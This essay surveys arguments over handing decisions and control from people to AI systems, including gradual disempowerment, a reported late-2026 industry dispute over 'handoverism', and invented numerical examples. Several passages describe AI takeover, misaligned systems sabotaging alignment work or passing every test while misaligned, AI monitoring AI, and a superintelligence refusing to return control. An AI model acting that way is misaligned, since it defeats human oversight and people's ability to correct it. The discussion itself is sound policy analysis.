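People may be unable to restrain a very capable AI that they don't trust. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* therefore treats deferring to trusted AI as one of the main ways to handle the risk. The trusted systems would do nearly all the work of building better successors, deal with outside dangers and make strategic decisions. Deferring would be safest with systems only slightly more capable than this work requires. They would also have to do the work well and not secretly act against people.

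The usual motive for handing control to AI, according to *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, is fear that a rogue superintelligence or a rival company will otherwise get ahead. The need for speed adds to the pressure. If an AI attacker can get through a bank's defences in two minutes, a defender who waits ten minutes for a manager's approval will be too late to stop it.

A country could in principle leave cyberdefence and AI safety research to machines and keep people in charge of everything else. But the systems that do safety research determine what later AI will be like, and people who no longer understood that research would have to ask an AI whether anything had gone wrong.

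In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. If a human committee approves every new AI model but relies on an older model's safety assessments, the committee still makes the decisions but has handed over trust. Kokotajlo wants the distinction because supporters of a risky plan can otherwise reply, accurately, that the AI is still in its data centre and that people make all the important decisions.

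### Whether to wait for evidence

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people can mostly deal with slow problems as they emerge. If people lose influence gradually, they can study the problem while it develops and use better AI to respond. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt to stop it.

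Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long without becoming either trustworthy or hostile, though he allows that it could. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could be working on alignment for years. They might help to align their successors better, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the more sudden kind of danger.

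The main reply is that people may lose the means of correction before they see that they need it. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes how people could lose their judgement this way. People can assess difficult work because they have done similar work themselves, but AI tends to take over the expensive decisions first, and those decisions taught them to judge. They can sound competent in reviews long after they have lost the ability to do the work, and nothing exposes the loss if the AI performs well.

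An invented example shows how waiting can make recovery slower. Suppose an agency has 100 experienced staff, needs 60 of them to operate without AI, and loses 10% of them each year without replacing them. Each experienced person can train four newcomers every five years. If the agency notices the problem after ten years, it has 35 experienced people left and can recover within five years. If it notices after 30 years, it has four left, and recovery takes about ten years. If it notices only after they have all gone, it has nobody to train newcomers.

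AI might be able to teach people the skills they have lost, since AI tutors have matched human ones in at least one trial. Those skills may therefore be easier to recover than the example suggests. Bargaining power is harder to recover, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen when they ask for their influence back.

Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if someone is collecting it. Davidson's argument supports delaying burdensome restrictions but is a poor reason to delay easy tests of what people can still do without AI.

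### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering a licensing system that lets only approved companies train the most capable AI. The system would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if the abrupt model is true, but raise it by 3 points if the gradual model is true, because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

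Assume first that exactly one model is true, and let $p$ be the probability that it is the abrupt one. The expected reduction in risk is

$$5p-3(1-p)=8p-3,$$

which is positive when $p$ is greater than 3/8, or 37.5%. So a government that thought the gradual model more likely could still have good reason to introduce licensing.

Both models could also be true at once, since a society that has slowly put AI in charge of everything could still suffer a sudden takeover. Let $a$ be the probability that the abrupt model is true and $g$ the probability that the gradual one is. Both probabilities include the cases where both models are true. If the two effects are additive, the expected reduction is $5a-3g$, and licensing helps when $a$ is greater than $0.6g$.

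| Abrupt model true | Gradual model true | Both true | Effect of licensing on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 0.8 points lower |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.2 points lower |
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 0.4 points higher |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | No change |

In the first three rows, the government's belief in the abrupt model stays at 40%, but licensing goes from a good idea to a bad one as the government's belief in the gradual model rises. Someone who is certain of the gradual model must think the abrupt model is at least 60% likely for licensing to break even.

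The effects of licensing may not simply add up. Adding them gives the net reduction of 2 points in the third row, where both models are true. If a sudden takeover would come first, the slow harm from licensing might not have time to matter, and the reduction could be the full 5 points. Licensing would then lower the overall risk by 0.2 points instead of raising it by 0.4. But if dependence on a few licensed systems also made a takeover easier, the result would be worse than the table shows.

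Changing the policy may be more useful than arguing about the probabilities. If the licences required companies to let customers switch easily to a competitor, and this cut the harm in the gradual case from 3 points to 1, the threshold for $p$ would fall from 37.5% to about 17%.

The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a comfortable loss of control were only half as bad as extinction, the 3 points would count as 1.5 and the threshold would be about 23%. Some people think a comfortable loss of control would not be bad at all, and their view became the subject of a public dispute in late 2026.

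### The dispute of November and December 2026

The dispute was about handover, a deliberate transfer of major decisions from people to AI systems. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers an October lecture that supplied one of the dispute's slogans. Ball said that people in the AI industry largely accept a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments, because they think it is inevitable rather than good. He rejected that future and thought its believers had overestimated how fast it would come, since they would have predicted that AI as capable as today's would cause far more unemployment than there is. In November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

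Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) drew attention to the word "handoverism". An employee of a big AI company told her that he saw no option after superintelligence except rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Others regarded it as one of the better outcomes. Teslo quotes Alexander's suggestion that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

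On November 25 Axios brought Anthropic into the dispute with *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view. It also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

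Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

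Two of Amodei's rivals had already spoken against handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

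All three executives, then, say they oppose handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders contradict his stated position. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo made the estimate after three weeks in the city, so it can only be a rough impression.

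The more important problem is that Amodei's distinction may not hold up over time, because each step of a gradual loss of control could count as completing a task. An AI that sorts tax cases is completing a task, and so is one that drafts the budget or summarises public opinion for a minister. If AI does all of these, the minister may still sign everything but have little influence over the result.

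Amodei makes an exception for AI that builds its own successors, and wants people to keep meaningful supervision of that work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September, though writing code is only part of building a successor.

In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that no company has a stable alternative to handover, though most know that people don't want it. He says every alternative he has seen would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart, except not building superintelligence.

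Mowshowitz discusses a plan from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use AI to monitor other AI and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. He admires Barak's account but points out that the plan needs a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Competition makes any such plan unstable. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that organisations succeed by committing to AI early, and end up handing more of themselves over to it whatever their original goals were.

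Mowshowitz may be right about existing plans, but that doesn't show a stable plan is impossible. His exception is also incomplete, because if a halt ended once researchers had solved alignment, people would still have to decide how much to hand over to the AI they could then safely build.

### The case for handover

Davidson thinks people shouldn't assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares human control in that case to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI would handle a war or a pandemic better, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, and people might get more of what they want by letting it decide. This argument applies only if there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned.

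An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, extends the argument to ethics. AI systems that reflect carefully on moral philosophy might be more likely to find the right answers, and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. This is a serious point, because people who supported slavery thought they were right. But if people couldn't follow the AI systems' reasoning, they would have no independent way to tell a moral discovery from a mistake.

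Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that a peaceful loss of relative power could be good even if the AI systems have goals of their own. He points to the decline of the aristocracy, which left most other people better off. He thinks people and AI systems could both gain from trade, and that people would live off property, as retired people do now, under laws that protected them. He also thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration. If they do, counting only human losses would be like judging the Industrial Revolution only by how it affected aristocrats.

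A critic asked what people could offer in trade, and whether they could earn as much on their property as AI systems would. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems earn 7%, and everyone reinvests everything. After a century people are about 130 times richer and still own about 94% of the total. After three centuries they own about a quarter. This example supports Barnett's claim that people can lose relative power and still get richer, but the result depends on their property staying safe.

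The law is therefore the hardest part of Barnett's argument. He points out that everyone else together could easily rob or kill any one person, and that the law usually prevents this. But most people want such laws because they need the protection too. AI systems might not need that protection from people. The critic doubted that chimpanzees or dolphins could ever have made a law that kept humans out of their habitat.

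### The case against handover

One objection to handover is that people have a right to govern themselves even if someone else would do it better. Amodei compared handover to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. In 1861, the philosopher John Stuart Mill objected that even under a perfectly good and wise despot, people who never had to manage their own affairs would become passive and stop developing their abilities. A defender of handover could answer that people already govern very little of their lives personally, and that most would accept a well-run health service from almost anyone, although voters can currently remove the people who run it.

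Handover might also be irreversible. An aligned AI would presumably return control when people asked, but people would most need control back from a misaligned superintelligence, which would have reasons to refuse. A promise to return control is therefore worth little unless people keep some way to enforce it, and a superintelligence might be able to defeat whatever they kept.

Both Davidson's argument and Alexander's suggestion depend on people being able to tell that an AI is aligned. Teslo doubts they ever could. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 80% of candidate systems are aligned. All of these pass every test, but 90% of the others are clever enough to pass too. Passing then raises the probability that a system is aligned only from 80% to about 82%. Better tests, or tools that showed what an AI was really pursuing, could raise it much further. Even then, a few hundred researchers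 might be convinced while billions of other people had to take their word for it, and people born after the handover would have had no say.
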